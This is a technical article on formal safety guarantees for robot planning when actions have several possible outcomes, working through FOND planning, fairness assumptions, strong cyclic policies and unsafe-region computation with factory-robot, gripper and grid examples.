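# Formal safety guarantees for robot planning when actions can have several outcomes

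## The planning problem and a factory robot as example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what a machine should do. A planner is a program that takes a model of the possible situations, the available actions, and what each action changes, and computes behaviour that leads to a goal. The simplest form of planning assumes that every action has exactly one result, but a robot's actions often turn out differently. For example, a gripper may drop the part, a wheel may slip, or another vehicle may be standing in front of the workstation. A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, completed before the robot moves, that none of the results in the model can bring the robot into a situation its designers have ruled out.

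### States, actions and goals

A planning model describes the world by a fixed set of variables, each with a short list of possible values. A state is one combination of those values. An action has a precondition, which the current state must satisfy before the robot can execute it, and an effect, which gives some variables new values. The other variables stay as they were. A goal is a condition on the state that the robot should bring about.

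When an action can end in more than one way, the model needs a list of effects instead of a single one. Braun, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, a set of lecture slides that follows a 2016 textbook by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, writes a planning domain as a triple (S, A, γ). S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ is a function

γ : S × A → 2^S

which assigns to each state s and action a the set of all states that can come next (2^S stands for the collection of all subsets of S). The action is applicable in s if γ(s, a) is not empty. A deterministic action has one member in that set and a non-deterministic action has several. No member carries a probability, so the model does not separate a result that happens in half of all attempts from one that happens once a year.

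### The factory robot

Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, distinguish each action's one nominal effect, which the designer intends, from any alternative effects, which are unintended but foreseeable and can occur instead. They built this distinction into Tumato, an existing planner that turns a description of a robot into constraints and solves them, and tried it on a mobile robot in a demonstration factory. The robot drives on three omnidirectional wheels and uses a small conveyor belt on top to take workpieces from one workstation and hand them over at another. People work on the same floor with no barrier between them and the robot.

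The model has four variables. The location is the corridor, the charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2. The battery is low or ok, the load is loaded or free, and the conveyor is on or off. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. There are eight actions:

| Action | Precondition | Nominal effect | Alternative effects | Resources | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `move_to_workstation_1` | in corridor | at workstation 1 | still in corridor | motors | 10 |
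| `move_to_workstation_2` | in corridor | at workstation 2 | none | motors | 10 |
| `move_to_charger` | in corridor | at charger | none | motors | 10 |
| `move_to_corridor` | not in corridor | in corridor | none | motors | 2 |
| `receive_workpiece` | at workstation 1, free | conveyor on, loaded | conveyor on, free; or conveyor off, free | motors, conveyor | 3 |
| `deliver_workpiece` | at workstation 2, loaded | conveyor on, free | conveyor on, loaded | motors, conveyor | 3 |
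| `stop_conveyor` | conveyor on | conveyor off | none | conveyor | 1 |
| `charge` | at charger | battery ok | none | motors | 50 |

Two actions that use the same resource cannot run at the same time. The durations are relative values, not seconds, and the planner uses them only to choose among ways of restoring safety after something has gone wrong.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor with a charged battery, no load and the belt off. If it executes `move_to_workstation_1`, it either arrives or, if something blocks or occupies the workstation, stays in the corridor. Once there, it executes `receive_workpiece`, which has three possible outcomes. In the intended outcome, the belt is running and the robot has a workpiece on board. An oddly shaped workpiece may instead get stuck on the way over, leaving the belt running and the robot empty. A workpiece that is too heavy may jam the conveyor,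 so the belt is off and the robot is empty.

Five of the eight actions have no alternative effect, so they never fail in the model. Vermaelen and Holvoet state this assumption explicitly for `stop_conveyor`. The modeller chooses to assume this, and every proof about the robot depends on that choice.

A belt that runs while the robot is in transit could drop workpieces and endanger people nearby. The safety condition is therefore

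(location = corridor or location = charger) ⇒ conveyor = off.

A state violates it when the location takes one of those two values and the conveyor is on, regardless of the battery and load values. That gives 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 fail states out of the 32.

The robot also has three goals, in order of priority. If the battery is low, it should become ok; if the robot is loaded, it should become free; and if the robot is free, it should become loaded. The last two goals keep the robot shuttling between the workstations indefinitely. No action in the table makes the battery low. The charge drains in the background, and a monitoring module (the software that converts sensor readings into values of the four variables) updates the battery variable when the charge becomes low. Omitting this change from the table is harmless for this safety condition, which does not involve the battery, so a drop from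 ok to low cannot turn a permitted state into a fail state.

### Why a fixed sequence proves nothing

A plan, in the narrow sense, is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor with the battery ok, no load and the belt off. An obvious plan for one delivery then has seven steps: `move_to_workstation_1`, `receive_workpiece`, `stop_conveyor`, `move_to_corridor`, `move_to_workstation_2`, `deliver_workpiece`, `stop_conveyor`. If every action has its nominal effect, the workpiece arrives and the belt never runs in the corridor.

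However, the table allows five runs of this plan, and four of them fail. If the robot does not reach workstation 1, it cannot execute `receive_workpiece`, and the plan stalls at the second step. If a heavy workpiece jams the belt, the plan stalls at the third step because `stop_conveyor` requires the belt to be on. If a workpiece gets stuck, the robot stops its belt, drives to workstation 2 and has nothing to deliver. If the delivery fails, the plan ends with the workpiece still on board. A controller that sent the commands without checking preconditions could do worse. After a failed first move, it would try to receive a workpiece in the corridor and might start the belt where the designers want it off.

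Every fixed sequence that continues after `receive_workpiece` either gets stuck or breaks the safety condition in at least one foreseeable run. After that action, the robot can be in any of three states, and `move_to_corridor` is the only action whose precondition holds in all three. In two of these states the belt is still running, so moving to the corridor takes the robot into a fail state. Checking the sequence only along its nominal path would not reveal these failures.

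The robot needs a policy, which maps states to the action, or set of actions, to execute there. The robot observes its state, looks up the entry, executes it, and observes again. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) describes the same contrast in terms of control theory, where an open-loop controller issues a series of commands according to a plan and a closed-loop controller keeps adapting its commands to current measurements. At workstation 1, with the battery ok, a suitable policy would stop the belt if it is on, try again to receive a workpiece if the belt is off and the robot is empty, and leave for the corridor if the belt is off and the robot is loaded. This policy has a different entry for each of the three outcomes that made every fixed sequence fail.

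Tumato computes a policy entry for each valid state. Two of the entries that Vermaelen and Holvoet print are for states that differ only in battery level. When the robot is in the corridor, empty and with the belt off, it goes to workstation 1 if the battery is ok and to the charger if the battery is low. The policy therefore also handles the draining battery, although no action effect describes the draining. To follow the policy, the robot must know which state it is in, which is what "fully observable" means in fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning.

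### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property requires that something never happens, while goal achievement, which computer scientists call liveness, requires that something eventually happens. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025), in *LTL Semantics for Tumato*, express both in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. G means "in all future states" and F means "at some future point". "There is never a collision" becomes G ¬collision, and "Whenever the robot is empty, it will later be loaded" becomes G(¬loaded → F loaded).

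Neither kind of property implies the other. A robot that sits at the charger forever with its belt off satisfies the safety condition but delivers nothing, while one that drives around with its belt running may deliver everything but violate the condition on every trip. The properties also differ in what can refute them. If the belt runs in the corridor even for a moment, the safety claim is false, but no finite recording can refute the claim that a delivery will eventually come, because it might still come after the recording ends.

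For safety, Tumato therefore requires every effect of an action, nominal or alternative, to lead to a permitted state. For goals, it considers only the nominal effect and relies on the fairness assumption that retries will eventually succeed. This difference is reasonable because if an engineer misjudges how often a workstation is free, deliveries are lost but the belt still stays off in the corridor.

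The word "safe" can be confusing here because part of the planning literature uses it for a property of goals. In Braun's slides and the textbook they are based on, a safe solution is a policy under which the goal remains reachable from every state the robot can get into. Such a policy avoids dead ends but may still pass through states that a factory would forbid. Vermaelen and Holvoet point out this difference, and their safety conditions restrict the states the robot may pass through on its way to the goal.

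### Writing behaviour by hand

Engineers have traditionally written robot behaviour by hand, often as a finite state machine. This is a diagram in which each state is a piece of behaviour, such as driving or grasping, rather than a combination of variable values. Arrows show which events switch the robot from one state to another. The notation is intuitive, and the programmable controllers in ordinary factory equipment have a graphical language based on it. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, report that industry still prefers state machines, and *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) lists several current toolkits for robots.

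The most direct design copies the intended sequence of actions, with one state for each, but it handles failures poorly. According to Iovino and colleagues, a robot with such a controller does not react to disturbances and can recover only by starting over. *Behavior Trees in Industrial Applications* (2024), a case study on charging explosives underground, notes that somebody has to intervene manually if the designer wrote no recovery transition. Designers can add transitions to fix this, but Ögren and Sprague count N² possible transitions among N modules, so ten modules allow a hundred. Each transition ties two modules together, and anyone who later adds or removes a state may have to re-examine many of them. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) lists this problem under maintainability.

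Behaviour trees are the main alternative to state machines. They arrange pieces of behaviour in a hierarchy that is evaluated repeatedly from the root, which removes most of the explicit transitions. Iovino and colleagues compared the two on the same mobile pick-and-place task, in simulation with a check on a real robot. Behaviour trees became easier to maintain than state machines as the task grew, but the choice of notation did not affect how the robot behaved during the task. A better notation helps the designer find and repair mistakes, but showing that none remain requires a separate argument.

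One way to look for them is testing, which covers the runs that somebody tried. A jammed belt that occurs once in several thousand pickups may never turn up. Verification goes further. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the finished controller can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) cites uses on parts of real autonomous systems, for instance to check whether sensor readings arrive on time. If the check fails, the designer goes back to the diagram, changes it and runs the check again. (The boundary with planning is not sharp, since the same paper uses model checking to generate plans for avoiding obstacles.)

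In proof by construction, the designer first writes down the actions, rules and goals, and the planner then accepts only policies that satisfy the rules. If there is no such policy, the planner reports a state for which it found no solution. *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Vermaelen, 2023) presents this report as feedback to the user. Vermaelen and Holvoet conclude that verifying the finished policy is unnecessary, though their translation into temporal logic would allow it. They are right if the planner contains no programming errors. An independent check would catch some of those errors, and it seems worth the effort for a machine that works among people.

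The factory robot example is small enough to work through entirely by hand. It has 32 states and 8 actions, which give 256 state-action pairs, and the preconditions leave 80 to consider. Vermaelen and Holvoet also ran their planner on a model with 2,688 valid states and 18 actions, or 48,384 pairs.

### CIRCA and planning for every failure

The idea that a planner should provide for every listed failure, likely or not, goes back at least to the 1990s and CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture. *Planning for Murphy's Law* (Musliner and Krebsbach, 1996) describes how CIRCA handled robots whose wheels slip and whose grippers drop things. The planner kept a stack of states still to be handled, starting with the possible initial states. It took the top state, worked out which outside events and ongoing processes could change it, chose an action, and added every state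 that could result to the stack, including all the outcomes of a non-deterministic action. If the planner could not avoid a catastrophic failure, it backtracked and tried a different action.

CIRCA also made worst-case assumptions about time: its own actions would take as long as possible, and dangerous processes around it would run as fast as possible. Musliner and Krebsbach summarize this approach as "Anything bad that can happen will happen, at the worst possible time." Each finished plan had to confine the system to a given set of states, keep it safe within that set, and achieve the current goals. Because the system stayed safe within that set, it could keep executing the plan for as long as the planner needed to prepare the next one.

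They argue that probabilities are irrelevant when a failure is wholly unacceptable, because the plan must prevent any such failure that can happen. This rules out an action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster just as it rules out one that fails half the time, and in a demanding environment there may be no acceptable actions left. By 1996, researchers at the University of Michigan had already added simple probabilities to CIRCA to judge which sequences of actions were worth planning for when resources were short.

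Vermaelen and Holvoet leave out probabilities for the more practical reason that designers can seldom estimate them accurately. They concede that designers who can should use a Markov decision process, a planning model that assigns a probability to each outcome. The argument from CIRCA, however, would hold even with perfect estimates, provided that the failure is intolerable at any probability. One can doubt that a belt dropping a workpiece in a corridor is such a failure.

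CIRCA planned for the states that could arise from the given starting points, and it modeled events outside the robot's control and how long things take. Tumato provides an entry for every valid state, but it models only the changes caused by the robot's own actions.

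## Kinds of non-deterministic outcome and what each allows a planner to promise

The guarantees a planner can give depend both on which outcomes are possible and on what the designer assumes about how they arise, for instance whether they occur at random or an opponent could choose them.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses T(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the robot executes action a in state s. This is the function γ from Braun's slides, restricted to applicable actions so that T(s, a) always has at least one member. A safety check tests whether every member of the set is a permitted state. An empty set would pass this test, so without the restriction the planner would approve an action that the robot cannot execute.

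### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Suppose a robot arm has to move a part from a table into a box. The part can be on the table, in the gripper, on the rim of the box, in the box, or on the floor, where the arm cannot reach it. The arm has five actions:

| Action | Where the part is before | T(s, a): where it may be afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `lift` | table | gripper or table |
| `carry_low` | gripper | box or table |
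| `carry_high` | gripper | box or floor |
| `slide` | table | box or rim |
| `push` | rim | box |

The gripper may drop the part during `lift`, `carry_low` or `carry_high`. If it drops the part during `lift` or `carry_low`, the part lands on the table. `carry_high` takes the part over the table's edge, so a part dropped during that action lands on the floor.

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan. Weak plans have some chance of reaching the goal, strong plans are certain to reach it, and strong cyclic plans reach it by trial and error. Lifting the part and then using `carry_high` is a weak plan because one run puts the part in the box, but another leaves it on the floor, where no action applies.

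Using `slide`, then `push` if the part stops on the rim, is a strong solution because every run ends with the part in the box after at most two actions, even though `slide` is non-deterministic. A strong solution never revisits a state. If it did, the policy would choose the same action there again, and the same outcomes could repeat forever.

Lifting the part and using `carry_low` is a strong cyclic solution. Each drop returns the part to the table, and the arm tries again. For such a solution, Cimatti and colleagues require that termination remains possible throughout every run and that every run that terminates ends at the goal. Both conditions hold here, although the arm could in principle fail at `lift` forever.

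*Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999) defined all three kinds of plan in temporal logic and gave an algorithm that provably returns a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists. Cimatti and colleagues later presented algorithms for all three, proved them correct and complete, and built them into a planner called MBP.

### What fairness assumes

The strong cyclic policy reaches the box only if `lift` does not fail forever. The fairness assumption rules out runs in which it does. As Schmalz and Jain put it, if the robot applies an action infinitely many times in the same state, each of the action's possible effects must occur infinitely often.

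In *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, Geffner and Geffner (2018) define fairness for individual runs. Every finite run is fair. An infinite run is fair if, for each state s that occurs in it infinitely often, every outcome of the policy's action in s follows s infinitely often. A run is complete if it reaches a goal, reaches a state for which the policy has no entry, or never ends. A policy is a strong solution if all its complete runs reach the goal, and a strong cyclic solution if all its complete *fair* runs do.

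In the gripper example, a run is unfair if the part stays on the table forever, because `lift` never picks it up. A run is also unfair if the arm lifts and drops the part forever, because `carry_low` never puts it in the box.

Fairness is easy to accept when outcomes are random. If `lift` fails nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, the probability of a hundred failures in a row is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. Geffner and Geffner state the general result that a policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1 in a Markov decision process with the same possible transitions. The designer only needs to know which transitions have a probability above zero.

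However, the result gives no deadline. The policy is strong cyclic whether lifts fail 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent of the time, but the arm needs ten lifts on average in the first case and a thousand in the second.

Fairness does not hold when the cause of a failure persists. Vermaelen and Holvoet give the example of a robot with too little force to drive up a hill. Repeating the action will never help, so they advise the designer to correct the model or the action. Their factory robot may have the same problem. If a heavy workpiece jams the belt, that workpiece could still be waiting at the workstation when the robot tries again. None of the four state variables records the workpiece's weight, so the model treats the second attempt like the first.

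### Why safety does not need fairness

Suppose the designer declares the floor a fail state. The policy that uses `lift` and `carry_low` can never put the part there, even if an adversary picks the worst outcome at every step. In that case, though, the part would never reach the box.

Any policy that is safe under a fairness assumption is also safe without it. A run that enters a fail state does so after a finite number of steps, and fairness excludes only infinite runs. Because every finite beginning of a run has some fair continuation, the assumption does not rule out any route to a fail state.

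Schmalz and Jain describe this as a game in which an adversary chooses the outcomes and tries to reach a fail state. They point out that the game does not conflict with fairness, since the adversary gains nothing by looping forever.

They also show how to turn a safety problem into a goal problem, so that planners written for goals can decide whether a safe policy exists. They add an artificial goal g as a possible outcome of every action in every state that is not a fail state, and they make each fail state a trap, where every action leads back to the same state. A strong cyclic policy for the new problem exists exactly when a safe policy exists for the old one. A policy that might enter a trap cannot be strong cyclic, because g cannot be reached from a trap. A policy that avoids the traps has g among the outcomes of every action it uses, so under fairness it eventually reaches g. Fairness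 here concerns only the artificial goal, so the proof assumes nothing about how often the robot's real actions succeed.

The converse does not hold: a policy that always keeps its goal within reach may still be dangerous. Suppose the arm gains an action `retrieve`, which picks the part up from the floor and puts it back on the table. Using `lift`, `carry_high` and `retrieve` is now a strong cyclic solution, because the arm can recover from every drop. It is also a "safe solution" as the textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso uses the term. In Braun's notation, the requirement is

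leaves(s, π) ∩ S_g ≠ ∅ for every state s that policy π can reach,

where leaves(s, π) contains the states in which the policy can end when it starts from s, and S_g contains the goal states. Under a rule that the part must never be on the floor, the same policy is unsafe.

The textbook's "acyclic safe solution" corresponds to a strong solution and its "cyclic safe solution" to a strong cyclic one.

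### Safe-Planner on robot arms

The name Safe-Planner also uses "safe" in the textbook's sense: the planner avoids dead ends, which are states from which the goal is out of reach. Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-Planner*, describe a program that builds strong cyclic policies out of ordinary plans. (They call these policies "strong" whether or not they contain loops, which differs from the usage of Cimatti and colleagues.)

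Safe-Planner first picks one outcome for each action and treats it as the only one. An existing planner for deterministic problems then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Safe-Planner restores the omitted outcomes and looks for states in which the resulting policy would stop short of the goal. It tries to plan from each of these states to the goal. If there is no such plan, it marks the state as a dead end, removes the actions that could lead there, and plans again. In the original gripper example, a first plan of `lift` and `carry_high` would have no way to continue if the object ended up on the floor. Safe-Planner would then give up `carry_high` and could use `carry_low` instead.

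Mokhtari and colleagues tested the planner on a real two-armed YuMi robot that had to put objects into a box the right way up. An object's orientation on the table is not known in advance, so the robot carries it to a camera, where an action called `check orientation` determines whether it points up or down. The policy specifies what to do in each case, so the robot turns the object over only when necessary.

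They also ran two tasks in simulation. In the first, an arm has to lift an object of unknown weight. If the object is too heavy at that distance, the arm pulls it closer and tries again. The policy contains loops, and the claim that it ends in success explicitly relies on fairness. In the second, a large object may slip from a single arm and fall off the table, which is a dead end, so a strong solution has to use both arms. The planner worked with software that checks whether the arms can physically make each movement. It needed about 25 seconds and two rounds of replanning for the first task, and slightly less time but nine rounds for the second.

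These trials show that such policies can run on a robot, but they are weak evidence about reliability because Mokhtari and colleagues don't report how many runs they did or how often the runs failed. In the YuMi task, the uncertainty is about what the camera will find, and no physical action goes wrong.

Safe-Planner solved 398 of 514 benchmark problems within 30 minutes each, against 346 for PRP, an established planner of the same type. Its advantage came from four domains with many misleading plans, which are short plans that reach the goal only with luck and do not extend to a full policy. Safe-Planner solved 194 of the 195 problems in those domains, while PRP solved 67. PRP solved more problems in the other eleven domains, 279 to 204. The comparison also favours Safe-Planner somewhat, since Mokhtari and colleagues ran it with whichever of two settings worked better in each domain.

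### Nominal outcomes and the coin flip

Standard FOND planning treats all outcomes of an action alike, so any of them can be a step towards the goal. This can produce odd policies. If the goal were to get the part from the gripper back onto the table, a standard planner could select `carry_low` because the gripper might drop the part. The policy would even count as strong cyclic if the arm could take the part out of the box and try again.

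Vermaelen and Holvoet exclude such policies by counting only nominal effects towards a goal, while still checking every effect for safety. In the gripper example, the nominal effect of `carry_high` puts the part in the box, so the action can count towards the goal. But the part may also drop onto the floor, which rules the action out if the floor is a fail state.

This model also needs less than full fairness. Each action's nominal effect must eventually occur if the robot keeps trying, but the alternative effects need never occur. This argument holds only if the nominal steps of the finished policy lead to the goal from every state, which needs a separate proof.

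The model has difficulty with actions that have no intended outcome. Vermaelen and Holvoet discuss a robot that flips a coin during execution. Suppose the designer writes a single action `flip` with heads as the nominal effect and tails as the alternative. The planner ignores alternative effects when it pursues goals, so it finds no plan for a goal that requires tails, even though flipping the coin until it shows tails would work.

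Their remedy is to write two actions for the same physical flip, one with heads as the nominal effect and the other with tails. The planner can then use the second action to obtain tails. Safety is unaffected because both actions have the same two possible results, so the planner permits both or neither.

The remedy also handles a harder case that Mokhtari and colleagues use to test their own method, in which a single action makes either x or y true and the goal requires both. No plan exists if the planner considers only one outcome. With two copies of the action, the planner can use one to obtain x and the other to obtain y, and under fairness, repeated attempts eventually produce each outcome.

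The nominal model therefore passes the test, but it needs a longer specification. An action with k ordinary outcomes may need k copies, and k can be large. Braun notes that an action which can cause any combination of n separate effects already needs 2^n lists of effects. The copies are unnecessary when the goal can be reached after either result. The YuMi robot's `check orientation` resembles a coin flip, but one nominal effect would be enough for it, because the policy would also have an entry for the state in which the object points the other way.

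### Fair and unfair actions together

Vermaelen and Holvoet consider only fair actions, while Geffner and Geffner let the designer label each non-deterministic action as fair or unfair. For an unfair action, the planner cannot assume that a particular outcome will ever occur, however often the robot repeats the action. The planner looks for a strong cyclic policy if all actions are fair and a strong policy if all are unfair. Geffner and Geffner's method translates planning into a logical formula and can handle a mixture of fair and unfair actions with little extra work.

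Their example is a grid with three rows and two columns. An agent stands in the middle row on the left, opposite an adversary on the right. The agent has to reach the right-hand column and can cross only into an empty cell. When it moves up or down, it travels zero, one or two cells at random. The adversary moves at most one cell per turn.

If the planner treated the adversary's moves as fair, it could accept a policy of waiting until the adversary steps aside. That policy fails if the adversary stays where it is. In Geffner and Geffner's solution, the agent keeps moving up and down until the two are two rows apart, then crosses. Taken literally, this fails if the adversary never leaves the middle row, because the agent is then never more than one row away. If the two take turns, letting the agent cross whenever the opposite cell is empty on its turn fixes the problem. To keep blocking, the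 adversary must then copy each of the agent's moves, but it cannot copy a move of two cells, and fairness guarantees that the agent will eventually make one.

The distinction could also matter in the factory, where several transport robots may share a floor and one may arrive at a workstation that is already occupied. Retrying is reasonable if the robot ahead eventually leaves, but if that robot is waiting for the arriving robot to clear the corridor, both could wait forever. The belt would stay off even then, because the safety proof already covers the outcome in which the arriving robot remains in the corridor.

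### Events that no action triggers

Some changes are not caused by the robot's actions. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, Chrpa and Karpas model these changes as exogenous events. Like an action, an exogenous event has a precondition and an effect, but the robot does not control when it happens. In one of their test domains, an underwater vehicle collects samples while ships move across the same grid, and a ship that enters the vehicle's cell destroys it. In another, robots carry items between rooms, and a fragile item may crack if the robot holding it has something in its other hand.

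A planner can include the effects of events in the outcomes of actions. Let δ(X) be the set of states reachable from states in X by a finite sequence of events, including the empty sequence. The worst-outcome check works as before if δ(T(s, a)) replaces T(s, a). For the factory robot, including battery drain as an event would add a second outcome with the battery low for every outcome with the battery ok.

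The drawback is that a single outcome may turn into 2^n outcomes if n independent events can each happen or not happen after an action. Chrpa and Karpas mention this exponential growth when they explain why ordinary non-deterministic actions are a poor fit for events.

An event may also make it impossible to guarantee safety in some states. Suppose a passer-by could switch on the factory robot's belt while the robot was in the corridor. Every permitted state there would be one event away from a fail state, whatever action the robot took. The only safe policy would be to stay out of the corridor.

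Earlier work on planning with events assumed that events are fair, so that, for example, a ship in the way will eventually leave. Chrpa and Karpas regard this as a strong assumption that may not hold in reality. They also reject the common practice of ignoring events and replanning whenever one interferes, because replanning cannot help after a ship has run over the vehicle.

Their own proposal is the robust plan, a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds whatever events occur in between. Every fixed sequence fails for the factory robot, whose actions can have several outcomes. In their model each action has only one outcome, so a sequence can succeed if no event can disturb the precondition of the next action or the final goal. For the underwater vehicle, a route that never crosses a shipping lane on the surface has this property. Human operators can follow such a sequence more easily than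 a policy, though many problems will not have one.

### Sets or probabilities

All these models list possible outcomes without their probabilities. Vermaelen and Holvoet left probabilities out because they are hard to estimate, and those of rare failures are the hardest. An engineer who observes 300 pickups without a jam can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the belt jams less than about once in 100 pickups. Lowering that bound to once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pickups without a jam, under constant conditions. Deciding whether a jam is possible is much easier. Vermaelen and Holvoet expect designers to learn of alternative effects from experts or from running the system for a long time.

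They assume that the nominal effect is more likely than the alternatives, so outcomes are not completely arbitrary. Their model ranks outcomes roughly by probability without assigning numbers.

Advocates of Markov decision processes can reply that an absolute guarantee is sometimes impossible and sometimes impractical. A test domain that Geffner and Geffner designed shows both problems. An agent has to get from one island to another. It can swim, which is quick but may end in drowning, or it can walk to a bridge and cross after moving any animals that block it. A planner that works with sets of possible outcomes always sends the agent over the bridge, however long the detour and however small the risk of drowning. Without a bridge, it reports that no solution exists. A planner that uses probabilities could weigh the detour against the risk, and without a bridge it could at least report how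 dangerous the swim is.

Some planners accept a limited risk by design. Mokhtari and colleagues describe RFF, which won the probabilistic track of the 2008 international planning competition. RFF extends its policy until the probability of reaching a state where the policy fails drops below a threshold. The resulting policy may still run into dead ends.

A limit on risk has to cover a stated period, because small risks accumulate. A robot that makes 200 deliveries a day makes 73,000 in a year. If each delivery carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in that year is about 7 per cent. For a factory with ten such robots, the chance is roughly one in two.

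The reply is convincing where no safe policy exists, or where the only safe policy keeps the robot at its charger, but less so for the factory robot, which can obey its rule by stopping the belt before it drives off. A designer can also combine the two approaches, using sets to exclude actions that might lead to a fail state and reliable probabilities, where available, to choose among the rest.

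## Which states and actions are safe

A planner can test an action against a safety condition by looking one step ahead. In Tumato, the designer writes the condition as a state rule, which must hold in every state that may come next. Vermaelen and Holvoet define the test as

allowed(a, s) ⇔ every effect in effect(a, s) satisfies all state rules,

where effect(a, s) contains the nominal effect and all alternative effects of action a in state s.

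For the factory robot, the rule is that the belt must be off in the corridor and at the charger, and 24 of the 32 states satisfy it. In these 24 states, the preconditions allow 52 state-action pairs, of which 44 pass the test. The other eight are all `move_to_corridor` at a workstation with the belt running. In each of those eight states, the robot can execute `stop_conveyor` instead, which passes.

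A policy entry may also contain several actions that run at the same time, provided they use different resources. Each action must pass the test on its own, because any of them may take effect first. For example, when the robot is at workstation 2, empty and with the belt on, it could start driving while it stops the belt, because the motors and the conveyor are separate resources. But if it reached the corridor before the belt stopped, it would be in a fail state, so Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner selects only `stop_conveyor`.

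The factory robot has at least one action that passes the test in every permitted state, but this is not true of other models. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a test problem in which a truck drives along a line and must not go past either end. The truck can change its speed by only one unit at a time. At speed 3 and one cell from the end, it has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time. The one-step test rejects its next move, but by then every alternative is just as bad. The mistake happened several steps earlier, when the truck accelerated or failed to brake, and the test allowed those actions.

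### A grid with a dangerous border

Vermaelen and Holvoet use a 5 × 5 grid that is small enough to check by hand. An agent can move up, down, left or right. The 16 border cells are fail states, perhaps because there are stairs next to them. A move takes the agent one cell in the chosen direction, but the agent may also drift one cell to either side. `move_right` can therefore end in the cell to the right, or in the cell directly above or below that one.

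The agent starts at the middle of the left edge of the inner 3 × 3 square. `move_right` passes the test because all three outcomes are inner cells. In the centre, all four moves pass because none can reach the border. But every move from the centre has three possible outcomes, two of which are corners of the inner square, and no action passes in those corners. From the top left inner corner, `move_right` may drift up onto the border, `move_down` may drift left onto it, and the other two moves head straight for it. An agent that only takes actions that pass the one-step test can therefore get stuck after two moves.

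Vermaelen and Holvoet show a policy for this grid that leaves many cells empty because they have no safe action. They note that Tumato would return such a policy only if the designer added assumptions that exclude the empty cells from the valid states. Without those assumptions, the planner finds no complete policy and returns nothing. This protects the designer, because a planner that requires an allowed action in every valid state cannot send the robot into a state without one. An assumption that excludes the inner corners would remove that protection. It would also be false, because the robot can drift into a corner from the centre, and the only allowed move from the starting cell may take it to the centre.

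### The unsafe region

A planner has to look more than one step ahead to find out which states are safe. A state s is unsafe if every policy has at least one run from s that enters a fail state. Schmalz and Jain call the set of all unsafe states the unsafe region and write it as 𝒰. A planner can compute 𝒰 by starting with the fail states and repeatedly adding every state in which each action has at least one outcome already in the set, until there are no more states to add.

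On the 5 × 5 grid, the number in each cell below is the round in which it joins the unsafe region, with 0 for the fail states:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 3 1 0
0 3 2 3 0
0 1 3 1 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The unsafe set starts with the 16 border cells. The four inner corners join first, because each of their moves may end on the border, which brings the total to 20. The centre joins next, because each of its moves may end in an inner corner, which makes 21. The remaining four cells, at the middle of each inner edge, have only one move that avoids the border, and that move may end in the centre. They join in the third round, so all 25 cells are unsafe. No policy can protect the agent anywhere on this grid, although the one-step test allows eight moves.

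A larger grid can have safe cells. On a 7 × 7 grid, the border has 24 cells, and the four inner corners bring the unsafe region to 28. The process then stops, because a robot in a cell next to an inner corner can still move towards the middle of the grid, and none of the three outcomes of that move is an inner corner or a border cell. The other 21 cells are safe. On a 6 × 6 grid, 12 of the 36 cells are already safe, so adding a single row and column can decide whether any guarantee exists.

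An action is safe in a state if all its outcomes are safe states. This is stricter than the one-step test, which only requires that no outcome is a fail state. On the 7 × 7 grid, 48 moves from inner cells pass the one-step test, and 40 of them are safe. The other eight are unsafe because they may end in an inner corner. If the designer adds a state rule that forbids the four inner corners, the one-step test rejects exactly those eight moves, and every cell that still satisfies the rules has an action that passes. In general, the one-step test is enough once the rules forbid every unsafe state instead of only the fail states.

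Schmalz and Jain describe the unsafe region with a function V, which is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones:

V(s) = 1 if s is a fail state,

V(s) = min over actions a of ( max over outcomes s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′) ) otherwise.

The inner maximum is 1 if at least one outcome of the action is unsafe. The outer minimum is 0 if at least one action has no unsafe outcome. At the centre of the 5 × 5 grid, each of the four moves can end in an inner corner, so all four maxima are 1 and the minimum is 1.

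Value iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes, solves such equations by applying them repeatedly to all states. It starts with V = 1 for fail states and V = 0 for all others. Values can only change from 0 to 1, and each round before the last changes at least one, so there are at most as many rounds as states.

The definition is strict because it takes the maximum over outcomes. Jain and colleagues also let the truck's attempts to accelerate or brake fail. If a failed attempt leaves the speed unchanged, a truck already moving towards the end of the line is unsafe at any distance from it, because every attempt on the way could fail. Assuming fairness would not help, since fairness sets no deadline for the brakes to work. The designer would have to model the brakes differently, for instance with an emergency brake that always works, and then justify that assumption about the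 real truck.

### A game against the outcomes

In the game described earlier, the minimum in the recursion is the robot choosing an action to keep V low, and the maximum is the adversary choosing an outcome to make V high. A winning strategy for the robot is a safe policy.

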